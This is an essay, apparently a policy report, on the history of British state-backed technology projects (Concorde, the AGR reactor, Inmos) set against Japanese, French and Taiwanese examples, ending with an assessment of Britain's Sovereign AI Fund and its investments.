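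Alvey's most plausible lasting benefit is the people it trained, some of whom must have used what they learned in later jobs. Oakley thought that several research assistants had probably moved into industry for better pay, but that many others had come from abroad and gone home when their contracts ended. He regretted that nobody had collected figures on where they went.

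## Why did Britain persist with Concorde and its own nuclear reactor?

Britain persisted with both projects because the people who knew most about them were usually the engineers promoting the work, and because ministers thought cancelling would do more harm than carrying on. The government let Alvey end after five years, but it continued with Concorde, a supersonic airliner built with France, and the Advanced Gas-Cooled Reactor (AGR), a British design for nuclear power stations, long after officials had set out good reasons to stop. Both projects began in the late 1950s, and Mintech inherited the bodies responsible for them.

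### How large were the losses?

*Two British Errors* (Henderson, 1977) put the two projects' combined loss at £4.4 billion in 1975 prices, or about £33 billion in 2023 prices. That was 12 to 13 times what all British universities spent on research in a year. David Henderson, an economist who had worked in the Treasury and the Ministry of Aviation, later ranked both projects among the three worst civil investments ever made, alongside the Soviet supersonic airliner.

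Henderson defined a loss as the difference between what Britain did and what it could have done instead. For the AGRs, he took the alternative to be American light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as a coolant. He estimated the costs and returns of both programmes year by year, including years still to come. He assumed that the American reactors would have run a year and a half late on average, against five years for the AGRs. Then he added interest, because money tied up in an unfinished power station could have earned a return elsewhere. At 10 per cent, for example, £100 spent in 1965 is equivalent to £259 in 1975. The AGR loss came to £2.1 billion at most, which leaves about £2.3 billion for Concorde.

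For Concorde, the alternative was not to build it. Henderson also put a price on the side effects, counting prestige and useful by-products as gains and engine noise and the problem of flying over other countries as costs. These sums ran from £10 million to £17 million and almost cancelled out. He subtracted another £28 million for the effect on the balance of payments, which made little difference to a loss in the billions.

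Much of Henderson's figure for Concorde is probably interest. Myddelton's *They Meant Well* (2007), a critical history of government projects published by the free-market Institute of Economic Affairs, puts the cost to Britain and France at £9.6 billion in 2007 prices. Britain's half would be about £800 million in 1975 prices, roughly a third of Henderson's figure. Even that is many times the £53.5 million ICL received in grants and aid.

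| | Plan | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First AGR station, Dungeness B, starts up | 1970 | December 1982 |
| Cost of Dungeness B | 1965 estimate | More than five times the estimate, or more than double after inflation |
| Concorde development cost | £160 million (1962) | £1,065 million (1973), or about three times as much after inflation |
| Concorde certified to carry passengers | End of 1969 | Late 1975 |
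| Concordes sold | About 150 | Nine |

The reactor estimate is the more disputable of the two. The physicist Richard Jones, in Soft Machines' *Revisiting the UK's nuclear AGR programme*, compares it with the cost of a light-water reactor that Britain did build, Sizewell B, which opened in 1995. On Henderson's assumptions it should have cost about £800 million in 1987 prices, but it cost £2 billion. Jones also points out that the AGRs went on to produce low-carbon electricity for decades.

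The first objection has some force, but Sizewell B is an expensive example. According to Wearne's *Evolution of UK Contract Structure for Nuclear Power New Build* (2015), it bore the preparatory costs of a series of stations that Britain never built. The second objection does not affect Henderson's comparison, since light-water reactors would also have produced low-carbon electricity. Henderson accepted that the AGRs looked much better compared with coal or oil.

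### The contest at Dungeness

In 1964 the government invited bids to build a nuclear station at Dungeness, on the Kent coast, using either British or American designs. The Atomic Energy Authority had designed the AGR, run a small pilot plant at Windscale and supplied data to the bidders. It then helped the Central Electricity Generating Board, the nationalised company that would own the station, to assess the bids. When Fred Lee, the Minister of Power, announced that the AGR had won, he told MPs that "we have hit the jackpot with this" (Hansard (1965)). The Authority had helped to judge its own design, a conflict of interest that also arises when AI developers test their own models.

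The winning bidder, Atomic Power Constructions, was also close to the Authority. According to Wearne, it had told the Authority it was leaving the nuclear business, and the Authority had hired it to study how to scale up the pilot plant. It then returned as a bidder with a new fuel element that the Authority had developed, while its competitors kept to the original specification. Kay (2002), in *Britain counts the cost of wasted energy*, calls the process "in effect" rigged. The Authority denied giving one bidder special help. The conflict of interest is beyond doubt, but the evidence of deliberate rigging is weaker.

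The result was also much closer than Lee implied. Patterson's *Going Critical* (1985) examines the board's published comparison, which put the cost of a unit of electricity at 0.457 old pence for the AGR and 0.489 for the best American design, a difference of 7 per cent. The American figure included a penalty of about 6.5 per cent because that reactor had to shut down for refuelling, while the AGR was supposed to refuel as it ran. Without the penalty, its electricity would have cost about 0.459 pence a unit, almost the same as the AGR's. By 1985 no commercial AGR had managed to refuel a whole core at full power.

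The comparison also treated the two designs as equally ready. The pilot AGR produced about 30 megawatts and each new reactor was meant to produce about 600, while a 200-megawatt American reactor had been running commercially for years.

### Doubts that never met

Tom Kelsey found in the National Archives that several officials had doubts about the AGR. The Ministry of Power's scientific advisers could not check the claim that it was cheaper, because the electricity board refused to give them the data. Others in the ministry feared that the design of the pressure vessel, the container around the reactor core, was not really finished.

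At the Treasury, Sir Alec Cairncross, head of the Government Economic Service, suspected the assessment was biased. His colleagues wondered why an American reactor should cost so much more to build in Britain. But they thought they lacked the technical knowledge to challenge the Authority, and they did not know that engineers in another ministry shared their doubts. Henderson blamed this partly on a system in which each department presented a single view to the Cabinet, so dissenters in one department rarely reached sceptics in another.

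James Callaghan, the Chancellor, overruled his Treasury officials in October 1966 because he feared for exports. A government can hardly sell a reactor abroad while publicly questioning whether it works, so the hope of exports became a reason not to examine the AGR closely, though no foreign country ever bought one.

Wearne blames the failure of Dungeness B mainly on the decision to sign a contract for an outline design. The steel lining of the pressure vessel became distorted, so the boilers did not fit, and builders had to dismantle and rebuild the upper half of its walls. Atomic Power Constructions stopped trading in 1969. By then the electricity boards had begun ordering more AGRs. They ordered four more stations in the first wave, and the government approved another two in 1978, all before Dungeness B had produced any electricity. Had the boards waited, they could have learned from the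 trouble there. Ordering early spread the failure from one station to the whole programme and made the mistake much more expensive to admit.

### The missing clause

The committee that proposed a supersonic airliner in 1959 included the aircraft companies and the government's research establishments, but not the Treasury. It thought the world might want between 150 and 500 such aircraft by 1970. Aubrey Jones, whose ministry promoted the idea, later admitted that his department had not tried to estimate the market.

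Britain and France agreed in November 1962 to share Concorde's development costs equally. Julian Amery, the Aviation Minister, insisted on no cancellation clause because he feared the French would pull out. Two years later the British wanted to leave. Roy Jenkins, the new minister, told the French government that Britain was cancelling, but British government lawyers warned that France could sue at The Hague and might win £200 million. That was two and a half times Britain's share of the original estimate, so staying in looked cheaper. Jenkins heard afterwards that the French had been about to give way.

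He had also warned the Cabinet that the British Aircraft Corporation could not survive losing both Concorde and the TSR-2 military aircraft. The argument was about keeping an industry alive, since few people in Whitehall thought the airliner would make money. Treasury officials doubted from the start that it could compete with slower jets, and reportedly multiplied the cost estimates by pi as a joke. By 1973 the estimate had risen by about that much, slightly more than threefold after inflation.

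The Concorde contracts gave manufacturers little reason to save money. Until 1968 the government paid their costs plus a profit. After that, a supplier's profit fell as its costs rose, but it could recover the profit by persuading the ministry to pay for better performance. Myddelton counts four times when Britain wanted to abandon the project and at least three when France did, but never both at once. The treaty kept both governments in because neither could leave cheaply without the other's agreement.

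### What the Cabinet did not hear in 1970

The best chance to cancel Concorde came when Edward Heath's government took office in June 1970. Mintech's officials told their new minister, Geoffrey Rippon, that "Concorde is not an economic project" and that scrapping it would save about £150 million. They warned that waiting for test flights at twice the speed of sound in 1971 would in practice commit Britain to finishing it. Board of Trade officials advised their minister, Michael Noble, to argue for cancellation because the airlines could run Concorde only with subsidies. Foreign Office officials thought that withdrawing would do little harm to Britain's application to join the European Economic Community.

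Very little of this reached the Cabinet. Rippon, who had been a junior aviation minister when the project began, wrote that it was too early to judge its prospects and stressed the foreign exchange it would earn. Noble's paper did not discuss whether to continue the project. Kelsey concludes that "ministers hoodwinked the Cabinet". This complicates Henderson's account of engineers capturing their ministers, because in 1970 the officials gave good advice and the ministers left it out of their Cabinet papers.

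The foreign exchange argument was weak too. In a 1974 answer in Hansard, the Treasury estimated that continuing Concorde rather than cancelling it would worsen the balance of payments by £30 million if no more aircraft were sold, and improve it by £10 million if all five spare ones were.

Heath complained that nobody in government could study such a question as a whole. He asked the Cabinet Secretary, Burke Trend, to review Concorde within the wider aircraft industry, but Trend looked at Concorde alone. In December the Cabinet refused to support the BAC 3-11, an ordinary wide-bodied jet that many officials thought more useful to the industry, partly because it could not afford both aircraft. Britain had spent about £460 million on Concorde by the end of 1972, roughly two-fifths of it after the summer of 1970, according to yearly figures in Hansard (1973).

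### An office that belonged to no department

Heath set up the Central Policy Review Staff in 1971 to advise the whole Cabinet on questions that crossed departments. It ran no programmes, so it had no project of its own to protect. Its first head, Lord Rothschild, opened his report on Concorde that November with the words "Concorde is a commercial disaster. It should never have been started." Even so, he recommended continuing. The government had rescued Rolls-Royce, which was making Concorde's engines, from bankruptcy in February, and the European negotiations had reopened, so cancelling was harder than it would have been a year earlier.

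The Review Staff had more influence later. In 1973 the manufacturers asked for another £150 million to develop a quieter Concorde with a longer range, and predicted at least 130 sales. The Review Staff and four departments reported jointly that even the improved version would not sell. They proposed stopping at fourteen aircraft for the airlines. The factories were equipped to make three a month and could have built that many in five months. Tony Benn, now Industry Secretary, had to fight his colleagues to get even this reduced programme through in 1974.

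In 1977 Sir Kenneth Berrill, Rothschild's successor, recommended that Britain build two more AGRs to keep its nuclear industry going and then switch to an American design. He estimated that this would save £15 billion to £20 billion over twenty years. Ministers approved the two AGRs but would not commit to the switch, which Benn, by then Energy Secretary, opposed.

### Did Whitehall learn anything?

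Kelsey's archival evidence shows that many officials learnt from Concorde and the British reactor, though Henderson thought in 1977 that nobody had. They went from planning 150 Concordes to stopping at a handful, and from the world's largest nuclear programme to a small one, with more reliance on coal. Kelsey calls these "masked cancellations". Henderson may have missed them because they were not obvious from public statements at the time.

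Weak demand from airlines helped officials end Concorde. The Boeing 747 could carry three times as many passengers, and by January 1973 Pan Am and TWA had both cancelled their options to buy Concordes. But officials still had to resist political pressure. Jacques Chirac, the French prime minister, told Harold Wilson in June 1974 that he wanted to build 200.

The reactor record fits Kelsey's account less well. In 1972 Sir Arthur Hawkins, who ran the electricity board, called the AGR decision "an economic catastrophe we must not repeat", according to *Why British nuclear flopped*. Two years later the government chose another Atomic Energy Authority design, the steam-generating heavy water reactor, based on a single 100-megawatt prototype. By January 1978 the design was clearly far from ready, and ministers went back to the AGR. They had repeated the error of Dungeness B almost exactly, but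 this time they stopped before building a station.

Changes of government made it harder to act on what officials had learnt. Barbara Castle, a Labour minister, recorded in her diary that most of her colleagues thought it politically impossible to cancel Concorde before the 1970 election but wanted to cancel it immediately afterwards. Labour lost the election, and Rippon took over.

In a 2013 article, *The UK: same as it ever was*, Henderson still thought his estimates were about right, but he accepted that the eventual move to an American-type reactor had been "a gain in realism". He gave most of the credit for preventing a repeat to the privatisation of electricity. Officials had learnt to be sceptical in the 1970s, but investors who could refuse to buy forced the industry to reveal its costs. In 1989 investors were reluctant to buy nuclear stations, and the estimated cost of electricity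 from a planned station at Hinkley Point rose from just over 2p a unit to between 8p and 10p. The government withdrew the nuclear stations from the sale.

### Does it depend on whom you race?

Kelsey uses this history to challenge the economist Mariana Mazzucato, who argues in *The Entrepreneurial State* and *Mission Economy* that governments can lead innovation by setting ambitious goals, as the United States did with the moon landing. He replies that in the 1950s and 1960s the Atomic Energy Authority had much of what she admires in NASA: plenty of money, freedom from close political control, an inspiring purpose and in-house designers who worked with private contractors.

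He thinks the AGR failed where NASA succeeded because Britain was competing with the United States, which carried out 69 per cent of the world's research and development in 1960, while NASA was competing with the Soviet Union. He thinks the AGR might have sold abroad if the Americans had not been selling reactors. He advises medium-sized countries to work with allies and international companies, buy some key technologies from abroad and be selective about which they develop themselves.

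Concorde does not fit this explanation well. The United States stopped funding its own supersonic airliner in 1971, so Britain and France won that race, yet they sold only nine aircraft, all to their own state airlines. Kelsey could answer that Concorde still lost to an American aircraft, the 747. But in that case Britain and France failed because they misjudged what airlines wanted, and they could have made the same mistake against a weaker competitor.

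NASA also had an easier test to pass, because it did not have to sell its moon landings. Concorde met its technical goal, carrying passengers at twice the speed of sound until 2003, but it also had to sell to airlines. An AGR had to produce electricity more cheaply than the alternatives. The boilers at Dungeness B would have failed to fit regardless of Britain's competitors, although buyers might have accepted the delay if there had been no American reactor on the market.

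Canada is another problem for Kelsey's argument. It had a smaller economy than Britain and faced the same American competition, yet it developed its own reactor, the CANDU, and sold it to South Korea, Argentina, Romania and China. A medium-sized country can therefore succeed against the leader, though one example does not show that success is likely. France supports his practical advice better. Around 1970 it gave up its own gas-cooled reactors for an American design built under licence, and it later got most of its electricity from nuclear power.

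Kelsey is more convincing on why weaker countries find it hard to abandon such projects. The United States had already reached the moon when it gave up its supersonic airliner, after spending more than $1 billion. Britain had few technological leads, and Benn told the Cabinet in 1974 that Concorde was the only British product "supremely better than anything else on offer". The Americans also had no treaty partner threatening to sue them.

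In 1971 the Centre for the Study of Industrial Innovation found too little solid evidence of useful by-products to justify a large project, although supporters of such projects often say that the by-products justify the cost even when the main product fails. The Centre had surveyed companies that worked on Concorde and on the Advanced Passenger Train, a high-speed British train. Most of the Concorde suppliers said their work had been straightforward, with no great technical novelty. More than 700 British companies supplied the project, so some of them probably did learn something valuable. Treasury officials had long warned that Concorde would keep skilled engineers from more useful work.

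## Did any state-backed computer or chip company succeed?

A few did, though none was British. Fujitsu and Hitachi grew behind Japanese trade barriers and later competed with IBM, and the Taiwanese state helped found TSMC, now the leading maker of advanced chips. Britain came closest with Inmos, a chip maker that the National Enterprise Board financed in 1978. The state sold its shares at a profit and Inmos engineers later built other firms, but Inmos could not survive as an independent company.

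### How Inmos got £50 million

Iann Barron, a British computer designer, was advising the Board when he met Richard Petritz, an American chip specialist, at a conference in Toronto in 1977. Petritz wanted $12.5 million to start a company. In *Inmos and the Transputer* (1998), Barron recalled that he thought this was too little, so he doubled the figure and changed the dollars to pounds. The Board told him to double it again. Barron then had about seven times what Petritz had asked for and had to think of ways to spend it. He added wafer-steppers, machines that print circuit patterns on silicon, which cost $1 million each, compared with $50,000 for the older equipment. This turned out well, because the rest of the industry soon wanted them too.

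Tony Benn, whose Bristol constituency was near the future design centre, objected to Americans getting rich on British public money. Prime Minister James Callaghan approved the plan anyway.

Inmos would start with memory chips, developing the manufacturing process in Colorado and then moving it to a British factory. The transputer would follow about five years later. It put a processor, memory and communication links on one chip, so that many transputers could share a task. Barron wanted to avoid competing directly with Intel and Motorola, whose customers already had software for their processors, so he aimed at parallel computing and at processors built into other equipment. He hoped to challenge the leaders later.

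Inmos's memory chips sold well, and Barron claims that the company held about 60 per cent of the world market for the fast type it made. But by 1984 it employed more people in the United States (844) than in Britain (544), according to Hart.

The Board had split the £50 million into halves. Barron says its officials told him that the split was for show, since Inmos would have no measurable results by the time it needed the rest. Margaret Thatcher's government then withheld the second half. In December 1979 the Board advised ministers to pay, but Labour MPs were still demanding the money the following July (Hansard, 1980). Inmos eventually got it, and later another £15 million, after Sir Keith Joseph had taken its case to the Cabinet three times. The delay hurt the British side most, because much of the first £25 million had gone to Colorado.

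### What the taxpayer got back

In July 1984 Norman Tebbit, the Trade and Industry Secretary, announced that Thorn EMI, a British electronics and music group, would pay £95 million for the Board's 76 per cent of Inmos. He said the state had invested £65 million and had also given guarantees, which Thorn EMI would take over (Hansard, 1984). A later minister put the profit at £29.6 million.

Inflation accounts for nearly all of that profit. If the state paid £25 million in 1978, £25 million in 1980 and £15 million in 1983, its investment was worth about £94 million in 1984 prices.

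*Chips with everything*, a study for Nesta (Marston, Shanmugalingam and Westlake, 2010), puts the state's total cost much higher, at £211 million, and Hart repeats the figure. Parliamentary answers and Barron's recollections support the lower sum for the shares. Grants may explain part of the gap, but the government refused to disclose them, calling them commercially confidential (Hansard, 1992), so the full cost is unknown.

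Tebbit also listed the Board's losses on other companies: £31 million on Nexos, £7.2 million on Insac, £4.5 million on Aragon and £75 million on Alfred Herbert. These losses totalled four times the profit on Inmos. But he left out the £24 million gain on ICL's shares, and Alfred Herbert was an old machine-tool maker, not a new venture. Liz Kendall cited Inmos when she wrote that Britain should have made fifty such decisions, but she did not mention Nexos or the other losses.

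### A good price and a bad buyer

Inmos lost £13.8 million in 1983 but began to trade profitably at the end of that year. It needed money to expand, and two offers would have provided some. AT&T, the American telephone company, offered $69 million for 60 per cent of the shares and promised to invest another $97 million in the Welsh factory. Ministers thought the price too low, and opposition MPs were furious at the idea of an American owner. Separately, a group of investors proposed to buy £30 million of new shares, but ministers withheld consent to that too because the company's prospects had improved.

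Thorn EMI bought existing shares from the government rather than new shares from Inmos, so the £95 million went to the Treasury and Inmos got no new capital. Barron thinks the lack of a second round of finance did more than anything else to ruin the company.

He had reason to blame the shareholders, but his own account also includes failures that money alone would not have fixed. Soon after the sale, customers found that some of the memory chips were unreliable. British engineers had suspected the equipment responsible in 1982, but the American managers had blamed the British staff. The transputer also reached the market without good compilers, the programs that translate ordinary programming languages into instructions for a chip, so many customers could not easily use it.

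Chip prices fell in 1985, and Inmos lost £17 million one year and £10 million the next under Thorn EMI, according to Tech Monitor. Peter Shore, speaking for Labour, had said ministers should wait for a better price. Given what followed, ministers sold at close to the best time for the taxpayer, but to a buyer that could not afford to develop the company.

Shore had also asked why the government had not kept a "golden share", which would have let it veto a later sale abroad. Tebbit answered that the state did not want one in Thorn EMI, and that Thorn EMI would have no wish to sell a successful company. In 1989 Thorn EMI sold Inmos to SGS-Thomson. The Chip Letter's *Inmos and the Transputer* (2023) points out that the French and Italian states largely owned the buyer, so the company Britain had privatised came under the control of two foreign governments. SGS-Thomson cancelled the next transputer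 after long delays and dropped the Inmos name in 1994.

SGS-Thomson is now STMicroelectronics, one of Europe's largest chip makers. Barron thought it had done what Inmos set out to do. Its owners kept it going through years of trouble, whereas Inmos's owners wanted to sell within a year or two of its first profits.

### Did Inmos lead to Graphcore, Welsh chips and Arm?

Kendall credits the investment with starting an industry that led to Graphcore and the Isambard supercomputer in Bristol, to the semiconductor cluster in Wales, and to Arm, whose processor designs are in almost every smartphone. The evidence is strong for Graphcore, mixed for Wales and weak for Arm.

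Graphcore, which designs processors for AI, is linked to the transputer through both people and firms. Its co-founder Simon Knowles worked on the transputer, according to the Bessemer Society's *Engineers House, Bristol* (2019). He later helped to start two other chip companies, Element 14 and Icera. David May, the transputer's architect, co-founded XMOS in Bristol in 2005, and Graphcore spent two years inside XMOS before it became a separate company in 2016.

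Bristol's chip industry had other sources besides Inmos. Fairchild, an American company, opened a design office there in 1972, partly because the city had few rivals to poach its engineers. Plessey trained hundreds more in nearby Swindon. Marston and colleagues also credit the local universities and the easy journey to Heathrow. Peter Claydon, who co-founded the chip company picoChip, told New Electronics' *Does Bristol have what it takes* that almost every silicon company in the area had some Inmos people. That is good evidence that Inmos trained the workforce, but it doesn't show how many of those companies would have existed without Inmos. The link to Isambard is weaker still, since that machine runs on chips from the American company Nvidia.

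Inmos's main legacy in Wales is its Newport factory building, which opened in 1982 after ministers had steered the company to south Wales. The plant is still Britain's largest chip factory and has had many owners. The Chinese-owned company Nexperia took it over in 2021, and the next year the government ordered Nexperia to sell 86 per cent of it on national security grounds. Vishay, an American company, then bought the plant. It announced a further £51 million of investment in 2024, with £5 million from the Welsh Government (2024).

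The cluster specialises in compound semiconductors, which can be faster and more energy-efficient than the silicon Inmos used. Much of the newer expertise came from IQE, a Cardiff company whose head also chaired the Newport plant before Nexperia took over. Inmos left behind the site and some of the skills, but later firms and later public money made the cluster what it is today.

Steve Furber and Sophie Wilson designed the first Arm processor at Acorn, a home computer company in Cambridge. When Arm became a separate business in 1990, Apple supplied the cash, the American firm VLSI Technology supplied design tools, and Acorn supplied the twelve engineers. Arm names all twelve in its own history, which does not mention Inmos.

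Some Inmos engineers joined Arm later. Arm's profile of its chief architect, *Richard Grisenthwaite*, records that he worked on the transputer before moving to another chip company and then to Arm in the late 1990s. He has led the development of Arm's designs since 2001. Kendall wrote that "one team of Inmos alumni" helped to build Arm, but she named nobody, and the founding team came from elsewhere.

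Arm's history would have supported a different argument for public funding. Acorn grew by winning the contract to build the BBC Micro, part of a public campaign to teach people about computers. The government paid half the cost of a secondary school's first machine, and at the start schools could choose between Acorn's and one from another British firm, Research Machines. Here the state was helping customers to buy, as Kendall's phrase "procurement decision" implies, whereas with Inmos it was buying shares.

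### How Japan kept several firms alive

In the late 1950s Japan was behind Britain in computing, as Britain had produced some of the world's first commercial computers. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) controlled imports and foreign investment, so it could decide who could buy foreign computers and bargain with the companies that made them. In 1960 it let IBM manufacture in Japan on condition that IBM licensed its patents to Japanese companies for a royalty of no more than 5 per cent. Britain could not have struck a similar bargain a few years later, because IBM was already manufacturing in Scotland.

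The next problem was that most customers rented computers, so a manufacturer had to pay to build each machine and then wait years for its money. A maker charging a fortieth of the price each month would take more than three years to recover it. In 1961 seven Japanese manufacturers set up the Japan Electronic Computer Company with cheap loans from a state bank. The company bought the machines that customers had chosen and rented them out, so the makers got their money at once.

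In *Computers Inc.* (1989), her history of the policy, Marie Anchordoguy stresses that this arrangement preserved competition. Customers chose the manufacturer, which had to buy back any machines they returned, so a company with poor computers suffered. ICL's government customers, by contrast, often had no choice of supplier.

After IBM announced a new range in 1970, MITI wanted fewer and larger companies, much as Benn had in Britain. The firms refused to merge, so the ministry grouped six of them into three pairs (Fujitsu with Hitachi, NEC with Toshiba, and Mitsubishi with Oki) and paid about half the cost of new models. The partners divided some of the work but kept competing for customers. They had a deadline, because Japan had agreed to end its import quotas on computers by the end of 1975.

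From 1976 to 1980 five Japanese companies formed a research consortium on very large-scale integration, the chip technology that Alvey later took up. The programme cost about 70 billion yen, including about 30 billion in state loans that were repayable if the work made money. About a hundred researchers worked in a joint laboratory on shared problems, such as equipment for printing finer patterns, while the companies did most of the research in their own laboratories. The state's share was worth roughly £60 million at the time, close to what Britain invested in Inmos, but it went to established companies that already had factories and customers and were spending more than the state was.

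Fujitsu overtook IBM in Japanese computer sales in 1979. Japanese companies came to dominate memory chips in the 1980s, and Barron remembered them as Inmos's only real rivals in its best market.

Japan's advantages are hard to copy. Fujitsu, Hitachi and NEC were large companies that also made telephone equipment, and some made consumer electronics, so they could survive losses on computers and use their own chips. The state telephone company was a demanding customer. By the late 1960s Japan also had the second-largest economy in the capitalist world, so several manufacturers could sell enough at home to cover much of their development costs. A British government could have kept more than one computer maker, but could not have given them a market of that size.

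The policy left Japanese customers with more expensive or less capable machines while the barriers lasted. MITI's approach was also unreliable. The ministry's Fifth Generation project missed its main goals, and Korean companies took much of the memory market from Japan in the 1990s.

### France's single champion

France chose a policy closer to Britain's. In the early 1960s the United States had blocked the sale of a powerful computer for the French nuclear weapons programme, and in 1964 the American company General Electric took control of Bull, France's main computer maker. The French government responded in 1966 with the Plan Calcul, which merged several small firms into CII and pressed public bodies to buy CII's machines. CII later joined Siemens and Philips in a European venture, Unidata, but in 1975 the government of Valéry Giscard d'Estaing abandoned it and merged CII with Honeywell-Bull,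 which relied on American technology. France had spent more than twice as much on its computer makers as Britain had. As with Alvey, the research outlasted the industrial aim. The plan's most durable result was probably the institute now called Inria, which still works on computer science and AI.

### What the better programmes had in common

| Programme | Rivals at home | Who chose the product |
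|---|---|---|
| ICL | None for the largest machines | Officials, who approached only ICL for these |
| CII | Bull, under American control | Public bodies, under pressure to buy French |
| Inmos | Few in its main products | Chip buyers around the world |
| Japanese computer makers | Six in the 1970s | Businesses and public bodies, mostly among Japanese machines |

Competition at home seems to have helped Japan most by giving customers an alternative. If one Japanese company made a weak computer, its customers could switch to another Japanese company, and the policy could still succeed. In Britain and France, the policy depended on one company's next range of computers. Having several firms was not enough by itself, though. Britain had several chip makers, including Plessey and Ferranti, but they relied heavily on military contracts instead of mass markets.

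TSMC shows that a single company can succeed if its customers are free to buy elsewhere. The UK government attributes its start to "significant investment by the Taiwanese government". The Taiwanese state put up nearly half the capital in 1987, and Philips, the Dutch electronics company, supplied more than a quarter, along with technology. TSMC made chips designed by other companies, most of them abroad and with no patriotic reason to buy from it. Inmos also sold to demanding customers, so that cannot explain the difference between the two. Unlike Inmos, TSMC had shareholders who kept investing, and it did not have to build a memory business and a new kind of processor at once.

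Conditions on state support worked when they didn't depend on politics. Japanese companies knew in advance that they would face foreign competition. Inmos's condition depended on a decision by ministers, so a change of government delayed its money for reasons unrelated to its progress. ICL had to repay the 1972 aid only if its profits were unusually high, and it never repaid any.

TSMC's timing is harder to turn into advice. The company began just as small firms that designed chips but could not afford factories were becoming common, and nobody could have been sure in 1987 that this trend would last.

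### What would have happened anyway?

All these judgements depend on what would have happened without the policy, which nobody can observe. Fujitsu might have prospered without MITI, as Honda did in cars against the ministry's wishes. Inmos engineers might have stayed in Bristol at Fairchild, started companies elsewhere or moved to California. A policy also looks better than it is if the government backs industries that are already promising, and worse if it rescues failing ones, as Britain often did.

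Older studies mostly compared supported industries with others and found little benefit. Richard Beason and David Weinstein, in *Growth, Economies of Scale, and Targeting in Japan* (1996), found that Japan gave more help to slow-growing industries than to fast-growing ones, and found no sign that the help raised productivity. This counts against the idea that MITI was generally good at choosing industries, though its computer policy could have been an exception.

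Economists have more recently looked for cases where state support changed for reasons unrelated to an industry's prospects. Réka Juhász, Nathan Lane and Dani Rodrik review this work in *The New Economics of Industrial Policy* (2023) and find it more favourable to state support than the older studies. Lane studied South Korea's drive to build heavy industry from 1973 to 1979, which the government began largely because it feared that the United States would withdraw its troops. The industries it chose grew faster than other manufacturing and kept their lead after the support ended. However, South Korea was a poor country adopting existing technology, which is easier than overtaking the leader.

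*Some Causal Effects of an Industrial Policy* (2019), by Chiara Criscuolo and colleagues, studied British investment grants using changes in the European rules on which areas qualified. When the maximum subsidy in an area rose by ten percentage points, manufacturing employment there rose by about 10 per cent. All of the gain came from small firms. Large firms took the money without increasing their activity, and productivity did not improve. Bill Fawcett had a similar worry when he gave Alvey's money to GEC and Plessey.

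*Industrial Policy and Competition* (Philippe Aghion and colleagues, 2015) found that subsidies to Chinese firms did more for productivity in competitive industries and when governments spread them across firms. This fits the contrast between Japan's six computer makers and Britain's one. However, it is also the study whose relevance to Britain is most doubtful, since China is large enough for many firms to compete in almost any industry.

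Pinelopi Goldberg and colleagues estimated in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (2024) that chip manufacturers learn from experience, but less than people often assume, and that much of what they learn benefits companies in other countries. If these preliminary estimates are right, a government that pays for a chip company's factory should expect to share the gains with foreign companies, even if it never sells the company abroad.

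## Should a government invest in national AI companies?

A government can reasonably buy small stakes in young AI companies if it can afford to lose the money and the companies still have to win their customers. The case for building up a single national AI company is weaker, because a government can get most of the influence, security and tax revenue it hopes for in other ways. Britain's Sovereign AI Fund spreads its money over many firms, but in December 2026 ministers also promised to buy chips from two of them, which brings back part of the problem Britain had with ICL.

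### How the Sovereign AI Fund works

The fund opened in April 2026 with £500 million. James Wise, a partner at the London venture capital firm Balderton, chairs it. According to Tech.eu's *Sovereign AI moving at speed "Craig David would blush at"* (2026), the fund generally invests £5 million to £10 million, mostly in a company's first funding rounds. The fund's pitch to founders, Sovereign AI's *Backing British AI Startups*, gives a range of £1 million to £10 million.

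*Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (HM Treasury, 2026) announced another £60 million for the fund that October, and *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) reported the same sum on Budget day. A month later, *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund backing British autonomous defence* (Cabinet Office, 2026) put the increase at £140 million. By the Treasury's figure, the fund has £560 million.

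Sovereign AI also offers things that private investors cannot. A company can get up to a million free hours on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. Sovereign AI's *Our first investments* (2026) values 3 million GPU hours, shared among six companies, at about £14 million, so a million hours is worth about £4.7 million, as much as a mid-sized investment from the fund. In return, the fund gets first refusal on future investments in some of these companies. Under the terms in Sovereign AI's *From investment to sovereignty* (2026), the state also pays for a company's first ten visas for research staff and grants them within one working day. Companies can also compete for public contracts and awards of up to £10 million.

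In a written answer to Parliament, *Sovereign AI Fund* (Narayan, 2026), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that an independent investment committee makes the "vast majority" of the fund's decisions. A government-owned company, British Technology Investments, makes the investments, and its board may decide exceptional cases. This arrangement should prevent the trouble Inmos had when a new government held back the second half of its money. But it also allows less scrutiny. MPs debating ICL in 1968 knew what the state was paying for its shares, whereas the fund keeps the size of each investment secret.

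Wise said that every company must have "the potential to be a huge commercial success". To see why, suppose the fund divides £500 million into 100 stakes of £5 million, each buying 5 per cent of a company worth £100 million. Later investors buy new shares, which cuts each stake to 2.5 per cent. If ninety companies fail, the other ten must return £50 million each to recover the taxpayer's money, so each has to be worth £2 billion. A fund that invests this early needs a few enormous successes because modest ones return too little to cover the failures.

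### What the money can buy

The fund had bought shares in at least seven companies by the end of November 2026. Global Government Forum's *UK government announces backing of British AI companies under new sovereign fund* (2026) lists the first three:

- Callosum writes software that lets AI run across different kinds of chip.
- Ineffable Intelligence wants to build AI that learns from its own experience instead of from human data. David Silver, who led reinforcement learning research at Google DeepMind, founded it.
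- Isomorphic Labs designs medicines. Alphabet, Google's parent company, set it up in 2021 as an offshoot of DeepMind.

Sovereign AI's *Portfolio Careers* also lists Cusp AI, which uses AI to find new materials. OLIX, a chip designer, became the fifth company in the portfolio in August, according to the UK government's *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips*. Fractile, another chip designer, and Agon, which builds simulated battlefields for training and testing military AI, followed in November.

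None of the seven sells a general-purpose model that competes with those of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Ineffable comes closest in ambition. The fund could not pay for such a competitor by itself. *Navigating AI Sovereignty* (2025), a report from ai@cam, the University of Cambridge's AI programme, puts the cost of training an advanced model at more than £1 billion, nearly twice the fund's entire budget.

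Even a single chip designer can become too valuable for the Sovereign AI fund to buy a large share of it. The Cabinet Office announced in *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026) that Fractile had raised more than £500 million at a valuation of over £5 billion. The government has not said how much of that came from the fund or from the British Business Bank, a state-owned bank that also took part. A £10 million cheque, the top of the fund's usual range, would have bought 0.2 per cent of the company. To own 10.5 per cent, the share the government took in ICL, the fund would have needed £525 million, almost all its money. A £10 million cheque would have bought about 3 per cent of Agon, which raised $70 million at a valuation of $450 million.

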